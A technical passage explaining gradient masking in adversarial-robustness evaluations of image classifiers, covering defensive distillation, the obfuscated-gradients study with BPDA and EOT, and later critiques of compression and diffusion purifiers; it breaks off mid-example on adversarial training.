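With two classes, the rival's probability depends only on the margin $g$. It is $p = 1/(1 + e^{g})$. The cross-entropy loss for the predicted class is $L = \log(1 + e^{-g})$, and its gradient is

$$\nabla L = -p \, \nabla g.$$

In exact arithmetic, the loss gradient therefore has the right direction, but the factor $p$ shrinks it. The earlier example $g(x) = 3x_1 + 4x_2 - 5$ has a margin of 20 at $(3, 4)$, so $p$ is about $2 \times 10^{-9}$. Multiplying both logits by 40 raises the margin to 800 and the length of its gradient from 5 to 200. The distance to the boundary is still $800/200 = 4$, but $p$ is now about $e^{-800}$, which rounds to zero even in 64-bit floating point.

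Most networks use 32-bit floating-point numbers. The smallest positive number this format stores at full precision is about $1.2 \times 10^{-38}$. Smaller values, called subnormal numbers, lose digits of precision as they shrink to about $1.4 \times 10^{-45}$. The rival's probability becomes subnormal at a logit gap of about 87 and rounds to zero above about 104. Some software replaces subnormal numbers with zero to save time, which makes the gradient disappear at a gap of about 87.

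Rounding can distort the gradient's direction much earlier. Software usually computes the gradient with respect to the two logits as $(p_1 - 1, \; p_2)$, where $p_1$ is the predicted class's probability. Just below 1, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are $6 \times 10^{-8}$ apart, so $p_1$ rounds to exactly 1 once the gap between the logits reaches about 17. The first component is then zero, and the attack's direction depends only on the rival's logit. If the logits in the example are $f_1 = 3x_1 - 5$ and $f_2 = -4x_2$, the computed gradient at $(3, 4)$ points along $x_2$ only, and the attack reaches the boundary at a distance of 5, although the true distance is 4. The error is small when one logit falls about as fast as the other rises.

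### Defensive distillation

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a training method that produces very large logit gaps, although that was not its purpose. Distillation was originally a way to transfer what a large network has learned to a smaller one. It uses a softmax with a temperature $T$, which divides every logit by $T$ before computing the probabilities. A high temperature makes the probabilities more even. Defensive distillation keeps the network the same size and has four steps:

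1. Train a network on the ordinary labels with the softmax at a high temperature $T$.
2. Record the probabilities it gives each training image at that temperature.
3. Train a second network of the same design to reproduce those probabilities, also at temperature $T$.
4. Use the second network to classify new inputs at temperature 1.

Papernot and colleagues expected the recorded probabilities to discourage overconfidence, because a badly written 7 might get 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1" instead of the single label "7". They also showed that for fixed logits, a higher temperature makes the output less sensitive to the input. They suspected that the weights would retain this low sensitivity after the temperature returned to 1, but said this needed further formal analysis.

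Training at temperature $T$ makes the logits grow to compensate for being divided by $T$. Suppose a two-class network trained at $T = 40$ is 94% confident about an image. The gap between its logits, divided by 40, must equal $\ln(0.94/0.06) \approx 2.75$, so the gap is about 110. At temperature 1, the rival class's probability is therefore $e^{-110} \approx 1.7 \times 10^{-48}$. A 32-bit float stores this as zero, and the cross-entropy gradient vanishes. At $T = 100$, a training confidence of 74% is enough to cause this. Changing the temperature does not move the decision boundary, because dividing every logit by the same positive number never changes which one is largest.

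The original evaluation used the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which uses gradients to pick a few pixels and changes each of them drastically. It measures distance as the number of changed pixels. Papernot and colleagues tried to push 100 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 into each of the nine wrong classes. Distillation at $T = 100$ cut the success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. Ordinary accuracy changed by less than 1.4 percentage points.

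They also reported that the average share of pixels an attacker had to change on MNIST rose from 1.55% to 13.79% at $T = 20$. But the attack stopped after changing 112 of the 784 pixels (14.3%), and at this temperature it succeeded on only 1.34% of its targets. The average therefore probably reflects the search limit more than the distance to the boundary.

The gradients that Papernot and colleagues measured, using 32-bit arithmetic, are also consistent with saturation. After distillation at $T = 100$, the average gradient amplitude was below $10^{-40}$ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with only 8 without distillation. They took the small gradients as a sign that the network had become smoother around the images. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) then reported that the defence also worked against FGSM.

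### What attacks on the logits found

In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) found that the absolute values of the logits summed to 5.8 on average in an ordinary MNIST network and 482 in one distilled at $T = 100$. They then changed JSMA to divide the logits by $T$ before the softmax, and simplified how it chose pixels. Against the distilled network, the modified attack succeeded on 96.4% of images and changed 36 pixels on average. Against an ordinary network, it succeeded on 86% and changed 45. Carlini and Wagner note that this comparison is not entirely fair, because they had adapted the attack to distilled networks.

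Their larger study of the same year applied the Carlini–Wagner attack, whose penalty uses logits and so avoids the softmax. Carlini and Wagner found adversarial examples for every image on the distilled networks. Against the easiest wrong class, their average distances were as follows:

| Network | Pixels changed, ordinary | Pixels changed, distilled | $\ell_2$ distance, ordinary | $\ell_2$ distance, distilled |
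|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 8.5 | 10 | 1.36 | 1.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.9 | 7.4 | 0.17 | 0.36 |

On MNIST, the number of changed pixels rose by 18%, whereas the original evaluation had reported a 790% increase. Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation adds almost no value. The $\ell_2$ distance on CIFAR-10 fits this conclusion less well because it doubled. However, 0.36 is still a small perturbation, and every number in the table is an upper bound.

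Carlini and Wagner obtained stronger evidence by training MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100. JSMA's success rate fell rapidly as the temperature rose, as in the original evaluation, but the correlation between temperature and the mean distance found by their own $\ell_2$ attack was $-0.05$. Raising the temperature made JSMA fail more often without moving the boundary farther from the inputs.

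They also obtained adversarial examples without using the distilled network's gradients, by attacking an ordinary network and testing the results on the distilled one. All the examples transferred once the wrong class's logit on the ordinary network led by 40. Between two ordinary networks, a lead of 20 was enough for nearly all examples to transfer. The transferred examples show that the distilled network is vulnerable, but they give only a loose upper bound on the distance to its boundary because they lie well past the ordinary network's boundary.

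### Saturation inside the network

A network can also saturate outside the softmax. In *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, Nayebi and Ganguli (2017) trained networks to be highly nonlinear and saturated, by analogy with computation in the branches of nerve cells. They reported state-of-the-art results against gradient-based adversarial examples on MNIST without training on any, and unprecedented robustness to iterative attacks. According to the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), Brendel and Bethge argued in a 2017 comment that the attacks had failed because of the numerical limits of the computation, and that attacks succeeded again once the computation was stable.

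A single sigmoid unit shows how this can happen. Its output is $\sigma(u) = 1/(1 + e^{-u})$, and software often computes its slope as $\sigma(u)(1 - \sigma(u))$. At $u = 20$ the output differs from 1 by $2 \times 10^{-9}$, so a 32-bit float stores it as exactly 1 and the computed slope is zero. The equivalent formula $\sigma(u)\,\sigma(-u)$ gives the correct slope of about $2 \times 10^{-9}$, because floats are much more closely spaced near 0 than near 1. Attacking the logits would not have solved this problem, because the gradient of a logit also passes through the unit.

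### Ballot classifiers that masked their own gradients

Ordinary networks saturate too, usually to a lesser degree. When Carlini and Wagner used a loss computed from probabilities, its gradient averaged about one millionth near the original image and one half at the closest adversarial example. *Busting the Paper Ballot* describes a case in which the gradient fell to zero after training without any defence. The researchers trained six classifiers to decide whether a bubble on a scanned ballot is filled in: a linear support vector machine, three convolutional networks (SimpleCNN, VGG-16 and ResNet-20) and two vision transformers. One training set contained only clearly empty or clearly filled bubbles, and the other added more than 420,000 artificial borderline marks.

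They ran 20 steps of PGD on three of the models, using 500 filled and 500 empty bubbles, and recorded when every component of the gradient was exactly zero. With the clear training set, ResNet-20 returned a zero gradient at the first step for all 1,000 bubbles. SimpleCNN did so for all the filled bubbles but none of the empty ones, and the support vector machine did so for none. For the empty bubbles, SimpleCNN's average probability for the wrong class was about $10^{-21}$, which can still be stored as a nonzero number, and PGD needs only the gradient's sign. Adding borderline marks to the training set reduced ResNet-20's count to 179, while SimpleCNN still returned a zero gradient for 498 of the filled bubbles.

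To find the cause, the researchers recomputed ResNet-20's last layer by hand for two similar-looking borderline marks. The first had logits of 49.2 and $-48.6$, and its computed probabilities were exactly 1 and 0. Subtracting the correct label, $(1, 0)$, leaves a gradient of zero at the output, and backpropagation multiplies the gradients in earlier layers by that zero. The second had logits of 18.5 and $-18.1$, which gave the wrong class a probability of $1.3 \times 10^{-16}$, and the gradient was not zero.

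The researchers attribute the zero to underflow in 32-bit arithmetic. The logit gap of 97.8 gives an exact probability of about $3.4 \times 10^{-43}$, which is in the subnormal range, so it becomes zero only if the computation discards subnormal numbers. They also suspect TensorFloat-32, a faster format with fewer digits that PyTorch uses for convolutions. This format has as many exponent bits as an ordinary 32-bit float, so it would mainly make the logits less accurate. They did not test 64-bit arithmetic.

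### The DLR loss and the two-class case

The study replaced cross-entropy with a modified form of the Difference of Logits Ratio (DLR), a loss that Croce and Hein proposed in 2020 and that AutoAttack uses. If $y$ is the correct class and $f_{(1)} \geq f_{(2)} \geq f_{(3)}$ are the three highest logits, then

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x, y) = -\frac{f_y(x) - \max_{j \neq y} f_j(x)}{f_{(1)}(x) - f_{(3)}(x)}.$$

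The loss is negative while the classification is correct, zero at the boundary and positive beyond it, so the goal of an attack is to increase it. With logits of 10, 4 and 1 and the first class correct, the loss is $-6/9 \approx -0.67$. Multiplying the logits by 40 gives the same value, $-240/360$. Any positive factor cancels because it multiplies the numerator and denominator equally and doesn't change the order of the logits, so the gradient of the loss doesn't change either. An attack that uses DLR would therefore take the same steps on a distilled network at temperature 1 as at temperature 100, apart from rounding.

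A two-class model has no third logit, so the ballot study drops the denominator and keeps $-(f_y - f_j)$, where $j$ is the other class. Using the second logit in place of the third would make the denominator equal the numerator for every correctly classified input, so the loss would be $-1$ everywhere on that side of the boundary, with a gradient of zero. The loss without the denominator is the negative of the margin function, so its gradient is $-\nabla g$ without the vanishing factor $p$. It depends on the scale of the logits, but an attack that uses only the sign of the gradient takes the same steps at any scale.

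The researchers then ran APGD with both losses on 500 filled and 500 empty bubbles. These are the resulting estimates of robust accuracy for four of the trained networks:

| Network | Borderline marks in training | Loss | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | yes | cross-entropy | 16.8% | 30.4% | 64.7% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
| ResNet-20 | yes | modified DLR | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
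| ResNet-20 | no | cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet-20 | no | modified DLR | 100% | 100% | 99.5% | 92.1% | 50.0% | 0% |
| SimpleCNN | yes | cross-entropy | 100% | 82.5% | 50.0% | 49.8% | 49.8% | 50.0% |
| SimpleCNN | yes | modified DLR | 100% | 82.4% | 50.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| VGG-16 | yes | cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 49.2% | 2.0% | 0% | 45.3% |
| VGG-16 | yes | modified DLR | 100% | 100% | 49.5% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |

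Some of the cross-entropy figures cannot be true robust accuracies. An attacker with a budget of 255/255 can turn any image into one from the other class, so the true robust accuracy at that budget is 0%. The ResNet-20 figures in the top row also appear to rise with the budget, which robust accuracy cannot do.

The same loss did little harm on other classifiers. The two losses gave almost identical results for the support vector machine and one of the transformers, and cross-entropy was slightly better on VGG-16 at two budgets. The ResNet-20 trained on clear bubbles scored 100% at 8/255 with either loss, even though its gradient had been zero for every bubble in the PGD test. A zero gradient makes a high score uninformative but isn't evidence that the boundary is close.

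Small error rates matter more for ballot classifiers than for most image classifiers. In the study's example, a race has a margin of 2 percentage points, and 12% of voters leave the contest blank. Even with a robust accuracy of 90%, meaning that the machine misreads a tenth of the adversarial bubbles, the trailing candidate can win if every ballot carries such a bubble and 30% of the voters whose ballots are then read as having two choices submit them anyway.

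### What a better loss cannot repair

Logit losses, rescaling and higher numerical precision all recover a gradient that is nonzero in exact arithmetic but that the computer has rounded to zero. They don't help when a defence first rounds each pixel to one of a few levels, because that step has zero slope almost everywhere, even in exact arithmetic. The gradients of every logit and of the DLR loss are then zero too. In *On Extensions of CLEVER*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) treat these problems separately. They use logits to avoid saturation. For layers with no useful derivative, they use BPDA, which substitutes a smooth function on the backward pass. For networks whose training has bent the loss surface around each image, they use gradients from many randomly perturbed copies of the image. The gradient at the image itself can be large and numerically correct but point the wrong way,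 and rescaling changes only its length.

Some attacks on distilled networks failed even with a non-zero gradient. JSMA still failed when applied to the logits, because it gives every logit equal weight. Carlini and Wagner explain that it will not change a pixel that raises the target's logit by 10 if the change also raises the least likely class by 15, although that class has no chance of becoming the prediction. Distillation magnifies such irrelevant differences along with the rest. FGSM also still failed after they divided the logits by $T$, and they could not explain why. *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019) later reported that simple targeted attacks based on the gradient's sign get past defensive distillation, so FGSM's failure was not evidence of a distant boundary either.

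## Nine defences from 2018 and the warning signs of masked gradients

Rounding pixels is one of many defences that leave an attack without a useful gradient. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) tested nine recent defences and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Attacks that worked around the missing gradients reduced accuracy to below 10% for six of the seven and to 55% for the other.

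### The nine defences and their remaining accuracy

In their slides, Athalye and colleagues count 13 defence papers accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). They studied the nine that claimed robustness, without a mathematical proof, against a white-box attacker, who knows the network's weights and the defence but not the random numbers that the defence draws when it runs. The excluded papers include two with proofs and one that claimed security only against black-box attackers, who cannot see inside the model. One of the nine papers was not intended as a defence. It used a measure called local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) to detect adversarial examples.

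| Method | Dataset | Budget | Accuracy under attack | Gradient problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 ($\ell_\infty$) | 0% | shattered |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | 0.005 ($\ell_2$) | 0% | shattered |
| LID detector | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 ($\ell_\infty$) | 5% | shattered |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 ($\ell_\infty$) | 0% | stochastic |
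| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 0.031 ($\ell_\infty$) | 0% | stochastic |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 ($\ell_\infty$) | 9% | vanishing or exploding |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | 0.005 ($\ell_2$) | 55% | vanishing or exploding |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 ($\ell_\infty$) | 47% | none found |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 0.015 ($\ell_\infty$) | 15% | none found |

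These upper bounds on robust accuracy are hard to compare across datasets. The $\ell_2$ budgets are normalised by image size, so they are not ordinary lengths. For the input transformations, the table gives 0.005, but the text of the paper gives 0.05. On ImageNet, the attacks had to produce a randomly chosen wrong class, which is harder than producing any wrong class.

The papers on thermometer encoding, input transformations, random resizing and PixelDefend also proposed combining their defences with adversarial training, but the table shows each defence alone. Adding adversarial training raised thermometer encoding's accuracy under attack to 30%. PixelDefend with adversarial training was no more robust than adversarial training alone. The first version of Athalye and colleagues' paper claimed to have circumvented all seven defences, but the published version counts Defense-GAN as only partially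 circumvented.

The 47% is for the method of Mądry and colleagues, which trains a network on PGD examples. The new attacks did not lower the 46% that the team had reported, which makes that figure more credible but does not prove it. Cascade adversarial training also kept roughly its claimed accuracy, but it shows that a network can have useful gradients and still be fragile, since the method of Mądry and colleagues keeps over 70% at the same budget of 0.015.

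### Shattered gradients and BPDA

Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect because the defence contains a non-differentiable step or is numerically unstable. Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of zeros and ones. With ten levels, the $k$-th entry is 1 if the value exceeds $k/10$, so 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Changing the pixel from 0.66 to 0.67 leaves the code unchanged, so the slope is zero there. The developers wanted to make the network less linear because they believed linearity caused adversarial examples. They tested the defence with an attack designed for the discrete codes, which reduced accuracy to 50%, or to 80% after adversarial training.

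Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) runs the real model forwards and substitutes a smooth function only when it computes gradients. Suppose a preprocessing step $q$ returns an image close to its input. BPDA can then treat $q$ as the identity function on the backward pass:

$$\nabla_x L(q(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x L(x)\big|_{x=q(\hat{x})}.$$

In words, the attack takes the gradient of the undefended classifier's loss at the preprocessed image and uses it to change the original image.

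Suppose $q$ rounds each coordinate to the nearest whole number before the classifier computes the earlier linear margin, $g(x) = 3x_1 + 4x_2 - 5$. At $(3, 4)$ the true gradient of the combined function is zero, but BPDA uses the gradient $(3, 4)$ and moves in the opposite direction. The rounded margin becomes negative after a distance of 4.17, near $(0.5, 0.67)$. The nearest change of class is at distance 3.54, near $(0.5, 1.5)$, so BPDA overestimates the distance by 18%, though its result is still a valid upper bound.

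For thermometer encoding, Athalye and colleagues replaced each entry on the backward pass with $\min(\max(x - k/l, 0), 1)$, where $l$ is the number of levels. This function has slope 1 wherever the pixel exceeds the threshold $k/l$. Rounding it up gives the original code, although they describe rounding down, which would give zeros. Their attack reduced the accuracy of the model without adversarial training to 1% at a budget of 0.015 and 0% at 0.031.

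When the encoding was combined with adversarial training, accuracy fell from 80% to 30%, below the 47% of an adversarially trained network without the encoding. Athalye and colleagues explain that the model had trained against the weaker attack, so it had not learned to resist a stronger one. Misleading gradients can therefore weaken a defence as well as inflate its score, if the developers train on the examples those gradients produce.

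BPDA usually needs more iterations than an ordinary attack because its individual steps are inexact. The smooth function should be used only in the backward pass, because using it in the forward pass too makes the attack search for the boundary of a different model. When Athalye and colleagues used it in both passes, the attack failed completely on PixelDefend and was many times less effective on thermometer encoding.

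### Stochastic gradients and Expectation over Transformation

A defence with random steps has a different gradient each time it runs. One of the ImageNet defences enlarges a 299-pixel-wide image to a random width between 299 and 330 pixels, then places it at a random position within a 331-pixel frame. There are 12,528 possible patterns of width and position. The developers attacked a small set of fixed patterns and measured 32.8% accuracy. They considered an attack on many more patterns computationally impossible.

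Expectation over Transformation (EOT) attacks the average loss over the random transformations $t$. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so the attack can estimate it from $N$ random draws:

$$\nabla_x \, \mathbb{E}_t\left[L(t(x))\right] = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\nabla_x L(t(x))\right] \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla_x L(t_i(x)).$$

The attack draws new transformations at every step, so it doesn't overfit to a few patterns and never has to run all 12,528. Athalye and colleagues used it to reduce accuracy to 0%. It made the model assign every image to its target class, even though they counted a success only if the model was wrong all ten times.

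Averaging the gradient over more draws makes the distance estimate more accurate. Suppose each gradient is the sum of a common part of length 1, which points straight to a flat boundary, and an unrelated random part of length 5. A straight search along one such gradient overestimates the distance by a factor of about 5. Averaging ten gradients reduces the factor to 1.9, and averaging 64 reduces it to 1.2. An attack that takes many steps overestimates the distance by less, because the random parts also cancel between steps.

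Stochastic activation pruning randomly switches off units inside the network and rescales the rest. Its developers had tested it only with a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues combined ten gradients per step and corrected a numerical fault in which dividing by numbers close to zero made the gradients explode. Accuracy fell to 9% at a budget of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031.

A randomised classifier has no single decision boundary, since each random draw produces its own. The minimal distance therefore depends on what counts as a change of class. Requiring ten wrong answers out of ten gives a larger distance than requiring only one, so researchers need to state the rule along with the distance.

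### Vanishing or exploding gradients and reparameterisation

Some defences run a network many times in sequence, which works like one very deep network. If each of 200 steps multiplies the gradient's length by 0.9, the gradient shrinks to about $7 \times 10^{-10}$ of its original length. With a factor of 1.1, it grows to about 200 million times its original length.

PixelDefend uses a generative model, a network trained to estimate how probable an image is. To remove any adversarial perturbation before classification, it searches near the input for a more probable image. Its developers considered an attack through this whole process impractical, partly because of vanishing gradients, and reported 46% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to avoid differentiating the search, and reduced accuracy to 9%.

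Defense-GAN works on the same principle. Its generator $G$ turns a vector $z$ into an image. To classify an input, the defence searches for the $z$ whose image is closest to the input, then classifies $G(z)$. Reparameterisation avoids this search by choosing $z$ directly. The attack minimises

$$\|G(z) - x\|_2^2 + c \cdot L_{\mathrm{adv}}(G(z)),$$

where $L_{\mathrm{adv}}$ falls as the classifier moves towards a wrong answer. If the defence searched perfectly, it would return $G(z)$ unchanged, so the attack only has to differentiate through $G$ once. The supplement to *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* reports that this attack succeeded on every image. The average distance was 1.46 times what the undefended classifier required.

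The real defence searches imperfectly and moves these images, so many of them no longer fool it. Athalye and colleagues therefore attacked it with BPDA, which produced the 55% in the table. Their budget was also large. If they normalised all their MNIST distances in the same way, it corresponds to an ordinary $\ell_2$ length of about 4, while attacking the undefended classifier took 1.45 on average. Reparameterisation defeated only the idealised version of Defense-GAN, and the results against both real defences in this group came from BPDA.

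### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest masked gradients:

1. **A one-step attack beats an iterative attack.** The iterative attack uses more information and should do at least as well. If it does worse, it has probably become stuck.
2. **A black-box attack beats a white-box attack.** A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can. The developers of thermometer encoding had measured 80% accuracy under their white-box attack, but 67% when they transferred examples from another network.
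3. **An attack with no limit on perturbation size fails on some images.** Such an attack could turn any image into one from another class. Against the strongest version of Defense-GAN, the developers' unlimited attack had succeeded on fewer than 5% of images.
4. **Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.** Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 or more points within the budget. Random directions are so inefficient in high dimension that a working gradient attack should find these examples first.
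5. **A larger budget does not increase the attack's success.** Every perturbation within the smaller budget is also within the larger one, and a much larger budget should make the attack much more successful.

All five signs compare the result of one attack with what another attack found or should have found. Unlike numerical tests, they do not check the gradient itself. Athalye and colleagues warn that the signs "may not perfectly characterize all cases of masked gradients".

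### Masked gradients that pass all five tests

The signs are most likely to appear when the gradient is nearly useless. A gradient that is only partly wrong can pass all five tests and still double the measured distance. One example is a linear margin $w \cdot x + b$ in 3072 dimensions, plus a sawtooth along a unit vector $v$ perpendicular to $w$. The sawtooth climbs with slope $\sqrt{3}\,\|w\|$ and drops back to zero every 0.001 units.

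The teeth are so small that they move the boundary by at most 0.0017. Between the drops, however, the gradient is always $w + \sqrt{3}\,\|w\|\,v$, which is at 60 degrees to $w$. An attack that follows this gradient travels twice the minimal distance $\Delta$ to reach the boundary, apart from the shift caused by the teeth.

The one-step and iterative attacks reach the same point, so the iterative attack does no worse. The success rate rises steadily with the budget and reaches 100% when the budget is unlimited. Random sampling also finds no adversarial examples that the gradient attack misses. The best of 100,000 random points within an $\ell_2$ budget moves only about 8% of the budget towards the boundary, and every image on which the gradient attack fails is more than half the budget away from it.

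A black-box attack that transfers examples from another network also does worse, as long as its directions are more than 60 degrees from $w$. For the ten images in the first section, whose true robust accuracy at a budget of 0.5 was 60%, the gradient attack would give a figure of 80%. A black-box attack that estimated slopes from the model's outputs at points much farther apart than 0.001 would expose the problem, because it would recover $w$ and find the true distance. The second test can therefore miss masked gradients if researchers choose a weak black-box attack.

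### Compression and the random-gradient test

The compression defences in *Keep It Real*, tested on ImageNet photographs, are a more realistic example. One of them, CRDR, has a setting that makes its reconstructions look more realistic. With realism set high, it passes the second test at a budget of 4/255, because a white-box PGD attack reduced accuracy to 35.88%, lower than the 59.80% left by a black-box attack on the bare classifier. It also passes the fifth, because PGD with 400 steps reduced accuracy to 1.30% at 16/255.

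Even so, the researchers found signs of some masking. The loss around an attacked image was much more irregular with CRDR than without it, with a standard deviation of 0.32 against 0.05. Accuracy also fell sharply when the attack ran for more steps. On 5,000 images at 4/255, it was 36.10% after ten PGD steps, 19.94% after 200 and 19.22% after 400. The paper's main comparison of defences uses ten steps, so its figures for CRDR are probably about 15 percentage points too high.

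Another compression defence, Hyperprior, showed much clearer masking. After 400 steps of PGD at 16/255, its accuracy was still 77.84%, against 79.20% without an attack. When the random noise described earlier replaced the compressor's gradient, accuracy was 76.58%, slightly lower than with the real gradient.

Attacks using BPDA showed how fragile Hyperprior was. HiFiC is a counterpart of Hyperprior trained to produce realistic images. The researchers trained a U-Net, an image-to-image network, to imitate each compressor on the backward pass. The table gives accuracies under ten-step attacks with a budget of 4/255.

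| Defence | Black-box PGD | White-box PGD | BPDA with identity | BPDA with U-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior | 48.76% | 78.84% | 10.94% | 0.98% |
| HiFiC | 59.52% | 11.83% | 44.65% | 24.04% |
| CRDR, high realism | 59.80% | 35.88% | 56.36% | 47.62% |
| JPEG | 65.68% | 8.72% | 18.70% | 5.19% |

Judged by the lowest accuracy in each row, HiFiC is more robust than Hyperprior (11.83% against 0.98%), but white-box PGD alone makes Hyperprior look far more robust. On HiFiC and CRDR, BPDA was much weaker than an attack using the true gradient, so a researcher who assumed masking and ran only BPDA would have overestimated both models' robustness.

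The researchers attribute the robustness of the realistic compressors to realism rather than masking. The results support the claim that these defences are harder to attack with the methods tried, but they do not rule out partial masking. The random-gradient test would not detect partial masking either, because an attack using a partly correct gradient still works better than one using a random gradient.

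### Incorrect gradients through diffusion models

Diffusion purifiers have replaced PixelDefend and Defense-GAN as the main purification defences that use generative models. They add random noise to the input, then use a trained network to remove it over many small steps, in the hope that any adversarial perturbation disappears with the noise. Computing an exact gradient requires backpropagating through every step, which takes a lot of memory. Most developers had therefore treated BPDA as the strongest white-box attack, according to *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023).

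BPDA with the identity function is a poor choice against diffusion purifiers because the identity function does not resemble the step it replaces. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compares how purifiers alter clean images and finds that diffusion purifiers change an image's structure considerably, whereas blurring and JPEG compression leave it nearly unchanged.

Better gradients have repeatedly lowered the published scores. DiffPure, an influential diffusion purifier, originally had a robust accuracy of 70.64% on CIFAR-10, according to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025). That evaluation approximated the gradient with the adjoint method, which solves a second equation backwards through the purification. According to *ADBM* (2024), this and later evaluations were flawed. One later evaluation approximated the purification with fewer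 steps, so it did not compute the full gradient. Another computed the full gradient but used too few attack steps or random draws. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) used exact gradients and EOT to address both problems, and reported 62.11%.

*DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) found errors even in gradients that were supposed to be exact. The errors came from checkpointing, which saves memory by storing only the image at each step and recomputing the rest on the backward pass. The recomputation must exactly repeat the original run, but earlier code rounded the time variable differently in the two runs, and the discrepancies accumulated over about 100 steps. On one CIFAR-10 image, the resulting error vector was as long as the true gradient.

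Kassis and colleagues conclude that the faulty gradient was nearly orthogonal to the true one. The length of the error alone does not show this, because a gradient of the correct length at 60 degrees to the true one would produce the same error, and an attack could still use it. Stronger evidence is that DiffPure's accuracy, scored the same way, fell from 62.11% to 48.05% when the attack used corrected gradients.

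They also found that the gradient's variance kept falling until they averaged about 64 random draws, whereas earlier attacks typically averaged 10 to 20. Some purifiers also use the original input to guide the denoising, and earlier attacks ignored this route from the input to the loss. By contrast, randomness in the graphics software caused a relative error of less than 0.01%.

Scores for diffusion purifiers also depend on how they treat randomness. Most earlier evaluations purified the final image once. Kassis and colleagues instead purified each image ten times and used two rules. The strict rule counts an image as robust only if all ten copies are classified correctly, and the majority rule uses the most common answer. They tested DiffPure and GDMP, a purifier steered by the input, at a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10:

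| Purifier | Gradient | Accuracy, strict rule | Accuracy, majority rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | BPDA | 32.81% | 72.27% |
| DiffPure | corrected full gradient | 17.19% | 39.45% |
| GDMP | BPDA | 27.73% | 53.52% |
| GDMP | corrected full gradient | 7.03% | 16.8% |

Under the majority rule, correcting the gradient lowers the scores by 33 and 37 percentage points. The results come from only 256 images and have no error bars, but sampling error at that size is about 6 points either way, far too small to explain these differences.

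The same corrections are relevant to a dispute about EOT. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) argues that averaging over all random draws, as EOT does, can mislead an attack, and proposes concentrating on the draws where the purifier is vulnerable. Kassis and colleagues found that the DiffHammer code used larger time steps in the backward pass than in the forward pass. After they corrected the gradients, DiffHammer beat ordinary EOT on DiffPure by only three images out of 256 under the majority rule. On GDMP it did worse than EOT, leaving 25.39% accuracy where EOT left 16.8%. These results suggest that faulty gradients caused much of EOT's apparent weakness.

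The largest correction was for MimicDiffusion, which starts from pure noise and uses the input only to steer the process. Its gradient requires second derivatives, which automatic differentiation software discards by default. The original evaluation reported 92.67% accuracy. With corrected gradients and 128 purified copies, Kassis and colleagues measured 25.78% under the majority rule and 2.73% under the strict rule. The scoring method also changed, so the corrected gradients do not explain the whole drop.

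Kassis and colleagues also designed an attack that makes smooth changes across neighbouring pixels and limits them using a measure of visual similarity. It reduced the accuracy of every purifier they tested to 3.13% or less under the majority rule. The attack has no $\ell_2$ or $\ell_\infty$ budget, so these results show that the purifiers are vulnerable but don't measure the distance to the boundary in either norm.

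*TARO* (2026) proposes a newer diffusion purifier and reports that it remained substantially more robust than two standard ones, which both fell to 0.0% under the same attack. The new purifier also resisted examples transferred from one of the standard ones, so this black-box test gave no warning sign. However, the direct attack averaged 20 random draws, fewer than the 64 that Kassis and colleagues recommend when accuracy is critical.

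## Networks that learn uninformative gradients

Training alone can give an ordinary differentiable network misleading gradients, even when there is no rounding step or purifier and the software computes every gradient correctly. The best-known cases come from adversarial training, which fits the network's weights $\theta$ to the worst perturbation of each training image:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|r\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(x+r, y)\Big].$$

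In practice, an attack approximates the worst perturbation. PGD does this well but multiplies the training time by roughly its number of steps. FGSM needs only one step, which made it an attractive substitute. The substitution works only if FGSM's perturbation is close to the worst one, which depends partly on the weights being trained.

### How a bent loss lowers the training objective

Training can reduce the loss on FGSM examples either by moving the boundary beyond the perturbation budget or by changing the gradient at the image so that FGSM moves in a harmless direction. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, call the second outcome a degenerate minimum. The loss on the FGSM example is low, but another perturbation within the budget produces a much higher loss.

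Suppose the input has a single coordinate $t$ and starts at $t = 0$, the budget is 0.6, and the margin function is $g(t) = 1 - 2t$. The boundary is at 0.5. FGSM moves to 0.6, where the margin is $-0.2$, so the network misclassifies the training example. Training could correct this by changing the margin to

$$g(t) = \begin{cases} 1 + t & \text{for } t \le 0, \\ 1 + t - 6t^2 & \text{for } t > 0. \end{cases}$$

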